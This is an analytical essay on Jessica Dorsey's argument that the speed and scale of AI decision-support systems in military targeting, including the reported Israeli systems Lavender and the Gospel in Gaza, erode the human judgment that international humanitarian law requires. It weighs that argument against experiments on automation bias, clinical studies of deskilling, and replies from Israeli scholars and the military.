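# Jessica Dorsey on speed, scale and automation bias in AI-supported military targeting

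## Targeting software, the law that governs it, and Dorsey's writings

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence to help decide what to attack. The software sifts drone footage, satellite images and intercepted calls and proposes people or buildings as targets, and an officer approves or rejects them. Lawyers call such a program an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS). Because a person makes the final decision, many people think these systems raise fewer problems than weapons that fire on their own.

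Jessica Dorsey, an assistant professor of international law at Utrecht University and managing editor of the law blog Opinio Juris, disputes that view. She argues that human approval means little if the software produces targets too quickly and in too large a number for the person approving them to examine. In her view, that person still formally approves the targets but no longer exercises the judgment the law expects, and civilians suffer as a result.

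She set out the argument in April 2024 with Marta Bo, a senior researcher at the T.M.C. Asser Institute in The Hague and an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, they wrote that speed, volume and complex data processing "may make human judgment impossible or, de facto, meaningless". They present this as a possibility, and only evidence from actual operations can show that it has happened in a given military. They also wrote that rapid decision-making is a worry with or without AI, so much of their objection is to speed itself, which AI increases.

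### What the software takes in and puts out

In Dorsey (2025), *Proportionality under Pressure*, the inputs to targeting software include satellite images, drone footage, intelligence reports and intercepted signals. A system can use these to assemble a picture of the battlefield, pick out movements or people that look like threats, or estimate what an enemy will do and how much damage a strike would cause. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in their SIPRI comparison *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort the outputs by how close they come to a decision. A system may describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (forecast troop movements) or prescribe (nominate a target or suggest a course of action). Some systems do only one of these and some do all three.

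Dorsey's main concern among the software's outputs is nomination, which means putting a person or object forward as a candidate for attack. For example, if data on a group of suspected fighters show a common pattern of daily behaviour, the software searches for other people whose data correlate with that pattern and lists them as possible targets. Those listed statistically resemble people who were themselves only suspects. Someone still has to establish that each person is a lawful target, which takes time and other intelligence.

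The same tools have many other uses. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats almost any repeated military decision that draws on large amounts of mixed data as a candidate for them. Their uses also change over time. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) give the example of Project Maven, a US military system that began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it and came to use it for targeting.

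Unlike an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons, which execute targeting decisions, from AI-DSS, which help humans make them. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will therefore attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error by an AI-DSS causes no harm until a human believes the output and acts on it.

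Much therefore depends on whether the human can challenge the output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed, together with automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny), can reduce the operator to passive approval. They write that the military is then in effect using its decision-support system as an autonomous weapon. Some equipment is designed to work either way. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

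### The targeting cycle

Dorsey ties her argument to the US joint targeting cycle, which NATO doctrine largely mirrors. The cycle has six phases, and staffs move back and forth between them.

1. Objectives: commanders define the strategic goals and the end state they want.
2. Target development and prioritisation: staff identify possible targets, verify them against intelligence and rank them. AI-DSS enter here, by nominating and ranking.
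3. Capabilities analysis: staff compare the available weapons and estimate their effects. AI-DSS enter here too, for instance with an early estimate of casualties or damage.
4. Force assignment: the commander commits particular aircraft, artillery or cyber units. Dorsey places the commander's main legal judgment about civilian harm in this phase.
5. Mission execution: forces carry out the attack. AI-DSS can track the target and keep its location current.
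6. Assessment: staff examine the results and adjust later operations.

Dorsey writes that AI enters the targeting cycle mainly in phases 2, 3 and 5. Blanchard and Bruun, who condense the cycle to four phases, broadly agree. They place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase but find AI-DSS across most of the cycle, including damage assessment. They doubt that AI-DSS yet do much to set overall goals.

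The order of these phases explains why Dorsey is not much reassured by human approval near the end. By phase 4 the software may already have influenced which targets the commander sees, how they rank and how many deaths the staff expect. A conscientious commander can reject any of this, but she needs some independent way of knowing that it is wrong, and her staff would have gathered that knowledge in the earlier phases.

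### Four rules for attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed forces fight, whatever tools they use. Four of its rules recur throughout Dorsey's work on targeting.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so an attacker may strike a warehouse full of rockets but not one full of flour.

The rule on precautions in attack requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Before bombing the warehouse, staff check recent imagery to see whether the rockets are still there, and they choose an hour when the street is empty.

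The broader duty of constant care requires a military to take care to spare civilians throughout its operations. For example, a headquarters might keep its map of schools and clinics up to date even in a week when it plans no strikes.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, a commander may not bring down an apartment block full of families to destroy one rocket launcher.

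The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, but Bo and Dorsey treat distinction and precautions as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

Proportionality gets most of the public attention, but Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, treats it as a final safeguard. On her reading, it applies only when a commander has taken every feasible precaution and still expects to harm civilians. There is no formula for it, and the test is what a reasonable military commander, acting in good faith on the information available at the time, would have concluded. Putting proportionality last makes her case more sensitive to tempo, because verification, which comes earlier, is the legal duty that most plainly takes time.

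It also exposes a weakness in the law. Planners must do what is "feasible", so a force under pressure can argue that its pace of operations made further checking infeasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that defence when a party has deliberately shortened the time for verification. Dorsey's argument needs something like this principle, because otherwise speeding up the targeting process would lower the standard by which lawyers judge it.

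### The texts, 2024 to 2026

The post by Bo and Dorsey appeared on 4 April 2024, one day after the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that Israeli forces reportedly used to generate human targets in Gaza. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz had argued that fast, large-scale target production erodes moral restraint. Bo and Dorsey added a legal analysis, chiefly of the duties to verify targets and to take constant care. Their post briefly outlines most of the later argument, including the human biases, the machine errors and the lack of regulation.

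Dorsey wrote her policy note of May 2025 alone, for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023. In it, she turns from precautions to proportionality and worries that militaries translate legal judgments into numbers. Her main example is the casualty cut-off value, a policy figure for expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Dorsey, Bo and colleagues presented governments with the concerns about human judgment and gaps in governance.

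Dorsey and Bo (2025) later gave the original argument its longest treatment in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, published in International Law Studies in June 2025. The paper covers the targeting cycle and the law of precautions, the Israeli military's reported use of AI-DSS since 7 October 2023, and then bias, system error and speed. Its conclusion is stronger than the blog post's. Dorsey and Bo argue that militaries increasingly use the systems for core targeting functions, which can constrain "or even exclude" meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal weight.

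In their November 2025 essay, Dorsey and Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, use systems engineering to explain how developers should plan, design, build and deploy military software so that legal duties shape it from the start. They also accept that AI, properly constrained, could improve humanitarian outcomes, a concession that readers of the Gaza pieces could miss. Dorsey had allowed for benefits in the policy note as well, so she objects to how militaries adopt and use the software.

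Her article on proportionality, which the International Review of the Red Cross published online in January 2026, expands on the policy note. Dorsey traces the habit of turning war into numbers from the computerised progress reports of the Vietnam War, through the drone campaigns after 2001, to AI-DSS. If militaries were already treating civilian deaths as a matter of thresholds before they had this software, then AI speeds up an older practice. That complicates her causal claim, because it is harder to tell how much of the harm in any one campaign comes from AI.

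Two Opinio Juris posts from the summer of 2026 apply the argument to the US war on Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), written with Asser Institute researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, starts from the bombing of a school in Minab. It adds a mechanism missing from the 2024 post, in which fast software carries outdated intelligence through to a strike before anyone rechecks it. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026), written a month later with Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, covers the companies that supply the models and the lack of tests under realistic military conditions. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, whereas earlier texts had mostly called for scrutiny and wider debate.

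Dorsey developed the argument that speed leads to failed precautions with co-author Bo, but the longer argument about quantification and proportionality is her own.

### Why diplomacy passed the software by

Bo and Dorsey write of the "unregulation" of AI-DSS, in quotation marks, and they accept that IHL applies to every strike the software supports. Their complaint is that diplomats spent years on autonomous weapons, mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and gave decision support much less attention. They think the likely reason is that a system with a human in the process looks like a mere aid. They add that the software is hard to regulate because it is dual-use, since the same facial recognition can unlock a phone or help find a person to kill. In their view, the neglect has helped make AI-DSS a normal part of warfare.

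SIPRI's comparison supports the factual part, as Blanchard and Bruun found in June 2025 that states had no dedicated multilateral forum for regulating AI-DSS. But they give a more mundane explanation for the gap. The autonomous-weapons talks grew out of alarm about drones and targeted killing, and their mandate has covered only weapons that attack without human intervention, whether or not those weapons contain AI. Decision support drew wide attention only later, with reports from Gaza and Ukraine. Both explanations can be true, but SIPRI's does not assume that having a human in the loop made anyone complacent.

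SIPRI's support is also less independent than it looks, because Blanchard and Bruun cite Bo and Dorsey's work and thank both for their help with the report.

The two pairs' recommendations differ in emphasis. Bo and Dorsey advise against adding AI-DSS to the expert group's agenda because they fear it would stall the group's work on autonomous weapons. They prefer the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Blanchard and Bruun lay out three options and see a case for each. Adding AI-DSS to the existing talks would draw on a decade of expertise about humans and machines in targeting, but it would either narrow the subject or overload the forum. A new process would have room for the whole subject, but it would take time and money and could produce conflicting rules for systems that overlap in practice. States could also leave AI-DSS to general discussions of military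 AI, which are flexible but likely to yield only high-level principles. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process, but they don't say that states need one.

A second gap concerns legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Autonomous weapons plainly fall under it, but it is unclear whether software that only informs a decision does. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the duty covers AI-DSS built into weapon platforms and those that influence how forces use their weapons.

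Requiring review would not solve the problem Dorsey raises. Assaad and Dorsey grant that Lavender and the Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, could in principle pass an Article 36 review. They see the difficulty in how a military uses such systems within the targeting cycle. A reviewer who examines the software before deployment may not know how many recommendations an officer will later have to get through in an hour.

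## How speed and volume encourage deference to the software

Dorsey doubts that human approval reliably prevents mistaken strikes. She argues that militaries want to decide faster than their enemies, so they adopt software that finds more candidates for attack in less time. Reviewers then have less time for each candidate and start to defer to the software, and mistakes that a careful reviewer would have caught lead to strikes. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps in this argument but thinner for deference, which researchers have mostly studied outside armed forces.

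### The race to decide first

Much of the military case for speed goes back to the OODA loop, a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A fighter observes what is happening, orients himself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. His action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. If one side completes the loop faster, the other keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed. Software can help with the first three steps. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how it turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture for observing and orienting, then generates and ranks courses of action for deciding.

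Bo and Dorsey agree with critics that the model suits particular tactical settings, such as air-to-air combat, but works poorly in cities. A pilot in a dogfight faces an opponent in open sky and may die if he hesitates. An apartment block doesn't move, so staff can take another hour to learn more about who is inside. Bo and Dorsey therefore recommend "tactical patience", which means waiting to see more, understand more and develop more options.

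That objection is stronger for some strikes than for others. An attacker facing a rocket crew about to fire, even in a city, has almost as little time as a pilot in a dogfight. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is a nuclear missile warning, since a missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. Commanders induce scarcity when they press their staff to keep up with the software. Dorsey's argument is strongest when the scarcity is induced, because the military could choose a slower pace.

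### More candidates, less time for each

Speed and scale usually occur together, but speed reduces the time for each decision, while scale increases the number of decisions and the pressure to act on them.

In a Bloomberg interview cited in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a senior US targeting expert said he could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes, and the interview describes his work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The paper also cites an account from Ukraine in which only two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and engaging it. Both accounts suggest that review time can become very short. Neither measures how many errors got through, and the US expert may have had better-organised evidence with Maven than without it.

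When staff time is fixed, a longer list leaves less time to review each name. To illustrate, suppose the software lists 37,000 people and reviewers spend 20 seconds on each, two figures from press reports on Gaza. The review would take about 206 hours, or about a day for twenty reviewers working ten-hour days. At ten minutes per name, it would take about 6,167 hours, or about a month for the same team. If the staff have only 206 hours, they can spend 20 seconds on every name, or spend ten minutes on each of about 1,230 names and leave the rest unreviewed.

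Scale also matters when reviewers aren't rushed. Suppose that 5% of the names on any list are wrong and that careful reviewers catch four out of five of these errors. They would still miss 10 errors in a list of 1,000 names and 370 in a list of 37,000.

Bo and Dorsey add that a long list of targets creates pressure to use it. They quote the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who argues that the speed and volume of recommendations make ignoring them feel risky. They also cite action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would give a better result, and think it largely explains why more targets make more strikes likely.

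The claim about action bias is the weakest part of the argument. A commander with a thousand approved targets may order more strikes simply because she can, or because her superiors count them. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* emphasizes such incentives, arguing that deliberation shrinks when a military associates success with the speed and scale of its targeting. That explanation doesn't require any bias, and none of the experiments described below measures action bias.

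Staffing also affects how much time reviewers can spend on each candidate target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A force could assign the people it saves to checking targets, but if it sends them elsewhere, a handful of reviewers must handle all the candidates.

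### What happens to a commander's judgment

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An officer may act on a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving a strike on a house even though a recent image shows a family living there. Or he may overlook the clinic next door and fail to act because the software raised no alert.

In her policy note, Dorsey warns that software may generate lists so long that staff have no time to verify them and skip the check entirely. She gives this as an example of automation bias, but it is a different problem, because staff who skip a check for lack of time may not trust the software at all. Training them to be sceptical therefore does little good if their orders leave them no time to follow up a doubt.

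Time pressure could also produce real over-trust. Amoroso and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, analytical thinking. Under a deadline, people tend to accept the fast answer, which relies on whatever information is in view. A recommended name is on the screen, but the reasons to doubt it may take effort to find. Amoroso and colleagues also describe an incentive that would affect even a clear-headed officer. If he overrides the software and is wrong, he takes the blame personally, but if he accepts a bad recommendation, he can blame the machine.

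Cognitive offloading means handing part of one's reasoning to an external system, as people do with calculators. It is often harmless, but Dorsey worries that a commander will assume the software has accounted for everything that matters and will rely on it more each time.

Dorsey expects that commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations without exercising their own judgment will become worse at complex assessments over the long run, a process known as deskilling. She thinks this would also damage the assessment phase at the end of the targeting cycle.

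Dorsey therefore sees friction, meaning the pauses and obstacles that slow a decision down, as useful. Designers often try to remove it for the sake of efficiency. Dorsey wants systems with checkpoints where a person must stop and decide, and timelines that allow more deliberation when the stakes are high.

Kahn and colleagues cite research that gives her some support. It finds that the best design measures against automation bias make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. But a pause alone may achieve little. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian because its training data included nobody who moved like that. A reviewer who also finds an unusual walk suspicious will probably miss the mistake,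 however long he looks. Greipl thinks time requirements may help but are unlikely to be enough.

### Experiments on identifying targets

On automation bias, Dorsey's policy note cites Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the wings and tail to identify pictured aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's. They had ten or seven seconds, and the pictures hid some of the features. After answering, most received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

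People's susceptibility to automation bias varied with their background in AI. Kahn and colleagues liken the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The table gives the share of cases in which participants changed their answer.

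| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the overall rates at which people changed their answers are higher, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but cadets still changed theirs less often. Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public barely did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest military education as a reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

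These results complicate Dorsey's account. The future officers deferred less than civilians, and neither group deferred much more to an algorithm than to a human. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be ordinary reliance on advice. Software would still make the problem bigger, since a human analyst could hardly supply recommendations at the same rate.

The comparison between cadets and civilians is weaker evidence than it looks, though. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, about what they would score by guessing between the two possible answers. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can do the task, so the difference between the groups may simply reflect the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft. The surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025,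 although Kahn and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the comparison.

To isolate automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, and counted how often people dropped their own answer to follow wrong advice from the AI. The public did this in 9% of trials, which is far from rubber-stamping. But the experiment required everyone to form a judgment before seeing the advice, which is some of the friction that Dorsey wants. An officer who opens a list of nominated targets sees the software's answer first, so the experiment may understate how much people defer without that friction.

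People can also trust software too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The case shows that people under stress sometimes reject a machine's correct output, although Bo and Dorsey write that stress and time pressure make people more likely to defer to machines.

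Better software will not necessarily solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users are less likely to catch them.

It is hard to generalize from these surveys to a targeting staff. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, classified ten aircraft and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Targeting staff have more training, other intelligence and colleagues who can object, all of which should reduce deference. They may also work for months under fatigue and pressure from superiors, which could increase it. The experiments show that some people abandon a correct judgment for wrong advice even when they could check it, but they don't measure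 how often a targeting staff does so.

### Deskilling in the clinic

Dorsey's evidence on deskilling comes from fields outside military targeting. Her policy note cites a paper by Prakash Shukla and colleagues on AI-assisted design and, for cognitive offloading, a 2019 study of how people's awareness of their own memory affects what they offload. In later work she adds the example of doctors who became worse at detecting cancer after using AI, which appears to come from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues.

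*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes that study in detail. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Because the study was not randomised, a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

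A newer trial found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Without it, their rate was 36.3%, not significantly different from their starting rate.

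A modest loss of skill would fit both studies, although the Polish one counted adenomas and the Norwegian one counted polyps. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the equivalent figure for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

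The software may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors and reported that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

On this evidence, deskilling is a reasonable worry, but researchers have not yet shown that it happens, even in medicine, the field from which Dorsey borrows the idea. It could be worse in targeting, because it is hard to keep up a skill without learning of one's mistakes. A doctor can find out from a laboratory whether the tissue she removed was an adenoma, but an officer may never learn that the man on his list was a civilian. This is still a guess about targeting staff, and colonoscopy results cannot confirm it.

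### Would staff do better without the software?

People who favour these systems can say that Dorsey compares them with an ideal commander. Real analysts get tired and miss things, and they have far more footage and intercepts than they can examine. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that going through all the relevant material could take people days or even years. They also cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which accepts that faster and broader analysis may help people make decisions that comply with the law and reduce risks to civilians. If software does an hour of sorting in a minute, staff could use the other 59 minutes to check the target. On this view, faster observation and orientation give the commander more time to decide. Acting slowly may also leave an enemy battery able to kill soldiers or civilians.

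Amoroso and colleagues doubt that software saves as much time as this suggests. Somebody has to check its outputs, and a reviewer cannot tell from a high average accuracy which outputs are wrong. If the system is opaque, working out why it made a recommendation takes even longer. They argue that in a nuclear warning, the checking could use up all the time the software saved.

Dorsey's argument applies most strongly to software that nominates people as targets, and much less to software that picks out vehicles. If software finds a truck in a thousand hours of video, an analyst can check the frame to see whether the truck is there. If it infers from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group, checking may mean redoing much of the investigation. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not transfer to another, and these two tasks are a good example.

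Staff may also spend the saved time on something other than checking. By his own account, the American officer who used Maven went from approving 30 targets an hour to approving 80.

Dorsey also responds to the point that unaided humans make mistakes. She argues that comparing humans and software separately is misleading, because the software changes how people decide, so the two produce the outcome together. Nadibaidze and colleagues call this distributed agency, and point out that a commander who sees only a few options will find it hard to choose any other.

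She is right that the error rates of an analyst working alone and of the software do not show how the analyst will perform after seeing the software's recommendation. But this does not mean that the two together do worse. To find that out, a military would have to give the same cases to staff with and without the software, allow both groups the same time, and count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately. None of the studies described above included such a test with targeting staff.

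A test of Dorsey's full argument would also have to vary the time per target and the number of targets independently. Each participant in the aircraft experiments classified ten pictures, so the results don't show whether a reviewer's judgment changes by the five-hundredth target.

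## The Gaza case and the replies to it

Bo and Dorsey based their first post largely on press reports about Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. According to those reports, software produces long lists of targets and officers approve them in seconds. The Israeli military denies the central claims. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out in The National (2024) that the military has not given outsiders independent access to its systems.

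### What the reports said

The reports describe three main systems. The Gospel recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender recommends people. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then looked for those characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb him there.

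The magazine's account of Lavender relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with such systems during the war. The table shows where the most quoted figures came from.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 targets a year before, 100 a day after | Aviv Kochavi, former chief of staff; an unnamed source gave similar numbers | Target production in Gaza before and after the military adopted AI |
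| 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Lavender's list at its longest |
| 20 seconds | One unnamed officer | The time he spent on each name |
| 90% accuracy | Unnamed officers | A manual check of several hundred names that Lavender had selected |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths | Two unnamed officers | The number the army accepted for each low-ranking target in the first weeks |

The first figure, 100 targets a day, comes from a 2023 interview with Kochavi quoted by The Jewish Press (2024). He credited it to a directorate of "hundreds of officers and soldiers" who used AI during an operation in May 2021, so it doesn't measure the software alone. Bo and Dorsey attribute that output to the Gospel. The Israeli researchers Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan write in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* that the Gospel generated 200 targets during the 2021 operation, or two days' worth at Kochavi's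 rate.

The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name used the time to check that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not reveal whether Lavender had marked a civilian man by mistake.

The officers also disagree about dates. +972 Magazine reported that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said the list of men to track grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If the first officer is right, much of the bombing came before the army gave that approval.

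### From hurried review to a breach of the law

Bo and Dorsey quote an Israeli official who said staff had "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. Another source described shelling a wide area around a phone's estimated position, killing civilians, to avoid the "little more work" needed to find a more accurate position.

Bo and Dorsey then apply the duties to verify targets and to take constant care. Officers with no time to look into a target seem unable to do everything feasible to verify it. Constant care also covers how a military sets its goals, and a headquarters that aims for as many targets as possible is not organising its operations around sparing civilians. They conclude that it is "very difficult to see how" Israeli personnel are complying with the law, without quite saying that the personnel broke it.

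The argument depends on what was "feasible", because a quick check breaches the duty to verify only if the officers could reasonably have done more. In the shelling example they apparently could have, since the source said a better position took only a little more work. The 20-second check is harder to judge without knowing whether anyone else examined the target and how urgent the strike was.

### What "90% accurate" means

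Bo and Dorsey write that the Israeli systems are reportedly accurate 90% of the time, and infer that one in ten "individuals or objects" will not be a legitimate target. This follows only if the 90% figure is the share of people on Lavender's list who were correctly included.

The figure could have meant that Lavender classified 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else correctly, which would be much worse. If 35,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants, it would correctly mark 31,500 militants and wrongly mark 226,500 other people, so almost nine in ten names on the list would be wrong.

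+972 Magazine's account fits the milder reading. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected and found that it was right in 90% of cases. On a list of 37,000, that implies about 3,700 errors. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2,400 to 5,000 errors.

How the staff defined affiliation with Hamas is a bigger uncertainty than sampling error. They reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government, so a civil defence worker might count as affiliated without being a lawful target. One source said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". If the staff checking the sample applied the label as loosely as the training data did, more than one in ten of the people they checked were civilians.

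One officer said that the army also lowered the rating threshold on days when it had too few targets, and that under a broader definition of a Hamas operative the system began to return police and civil defence staff. Since the list peaked at 37,000 names, the army may have measured the 90% accuracy rate on a shorter, stricter list, in which case the error rate on the longest list would be higher.

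Some errors arose after Lavender had rated a person. The same officer said most of its mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. A check on whether the original owner belonged to Hamas could miss this.

The one-in-ten figure may therefore be too low for people. It has no basis for objects, because the magazine's figure concerned only Lavender. The 3,700 figure is also not an estimate of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

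### Did anyone check again?

Mimran and Dahan replied to Bo and Dorsey on the same blog in April 2024. They argue that the software is used only at an early stage of intelligence work. An officer's proposal then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and sometimes reject it.

They call the magazine's account alarming if accurate, and concede that rapid target generation with little time for review may fall short of the duty to take precautions. They also acknowledge that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting. Their defence therefore relies mainly on the target room.

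The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) makes a similar case. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must independently examine the intelligence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. It adds that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for a target.

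These statements mostly describe rules, whereas the officers described what they did in particular weeks. The IDF also told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a private lecture that the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gave in 2023, before the war. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that humans make the final decisions.

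Both sides' accounts include another step between reviewing a name and bombing. The officer who spent 20 seconds on a name said that permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". But staff can estimate how many bystanders a bomb will kill without rechecking whether the man is a militant. Pointing to the target room answers Bo and Dorsey's objection only if someone there rechecked the identification.

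In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) suggests that Israel is describing how the tools and the review should work, while the officers are describing what happened in the first weeks, so both may be describing something real. He points to the air force's announcement that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time and finds careful review at that pace implausible.

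Elliott's figures show less than he suggests. They are evidence of haste in general, but not much evidence of deference to Lavender. If each lawyer reviewed different targets, ten lawyers would have almost 17 minutes per target, which is quick but fifty times longer than 20 seconds. Elliott accepts that the military had probably validated some of the sites already. The first 100 hours also ended well before the army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's lists.

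Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in the comments that the law doesn't require a lawyer to review every target, because commanders are trained to apply it themselves. He also criticised Elliott for basing an accusation of widespread crimes on unnamed sources. Elliott answered that Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its strikes are lawful, and that he trusted the outlets' journalism.

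Dorsey and Bo returned to the case in their 2025 journal article, after most of these replies had appeared. They argue there that militaries use the software for core targeting functions. If so, the software matters even though it is used early in the targeting process, because a target room can review only the candidates that reach it. But their case study concerns the reported use of the systems, so it cannot settle whether the target room rechecked the names.

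That is a factual question, and the military could largely settle it by releasing records of how long staff in target rooms spent on each Lavender name and how often they rejected one. Mimran and Dahan say that rejections happened but don't say how often.

### How much checking was feasible?

Even with complete records, lawyers could disagree about how much verification the law required. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point and the University of Reading, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context, since reviewing Lavender's output is one step among several. How much verification is reasonable also depends on the target and the pace of the battle.

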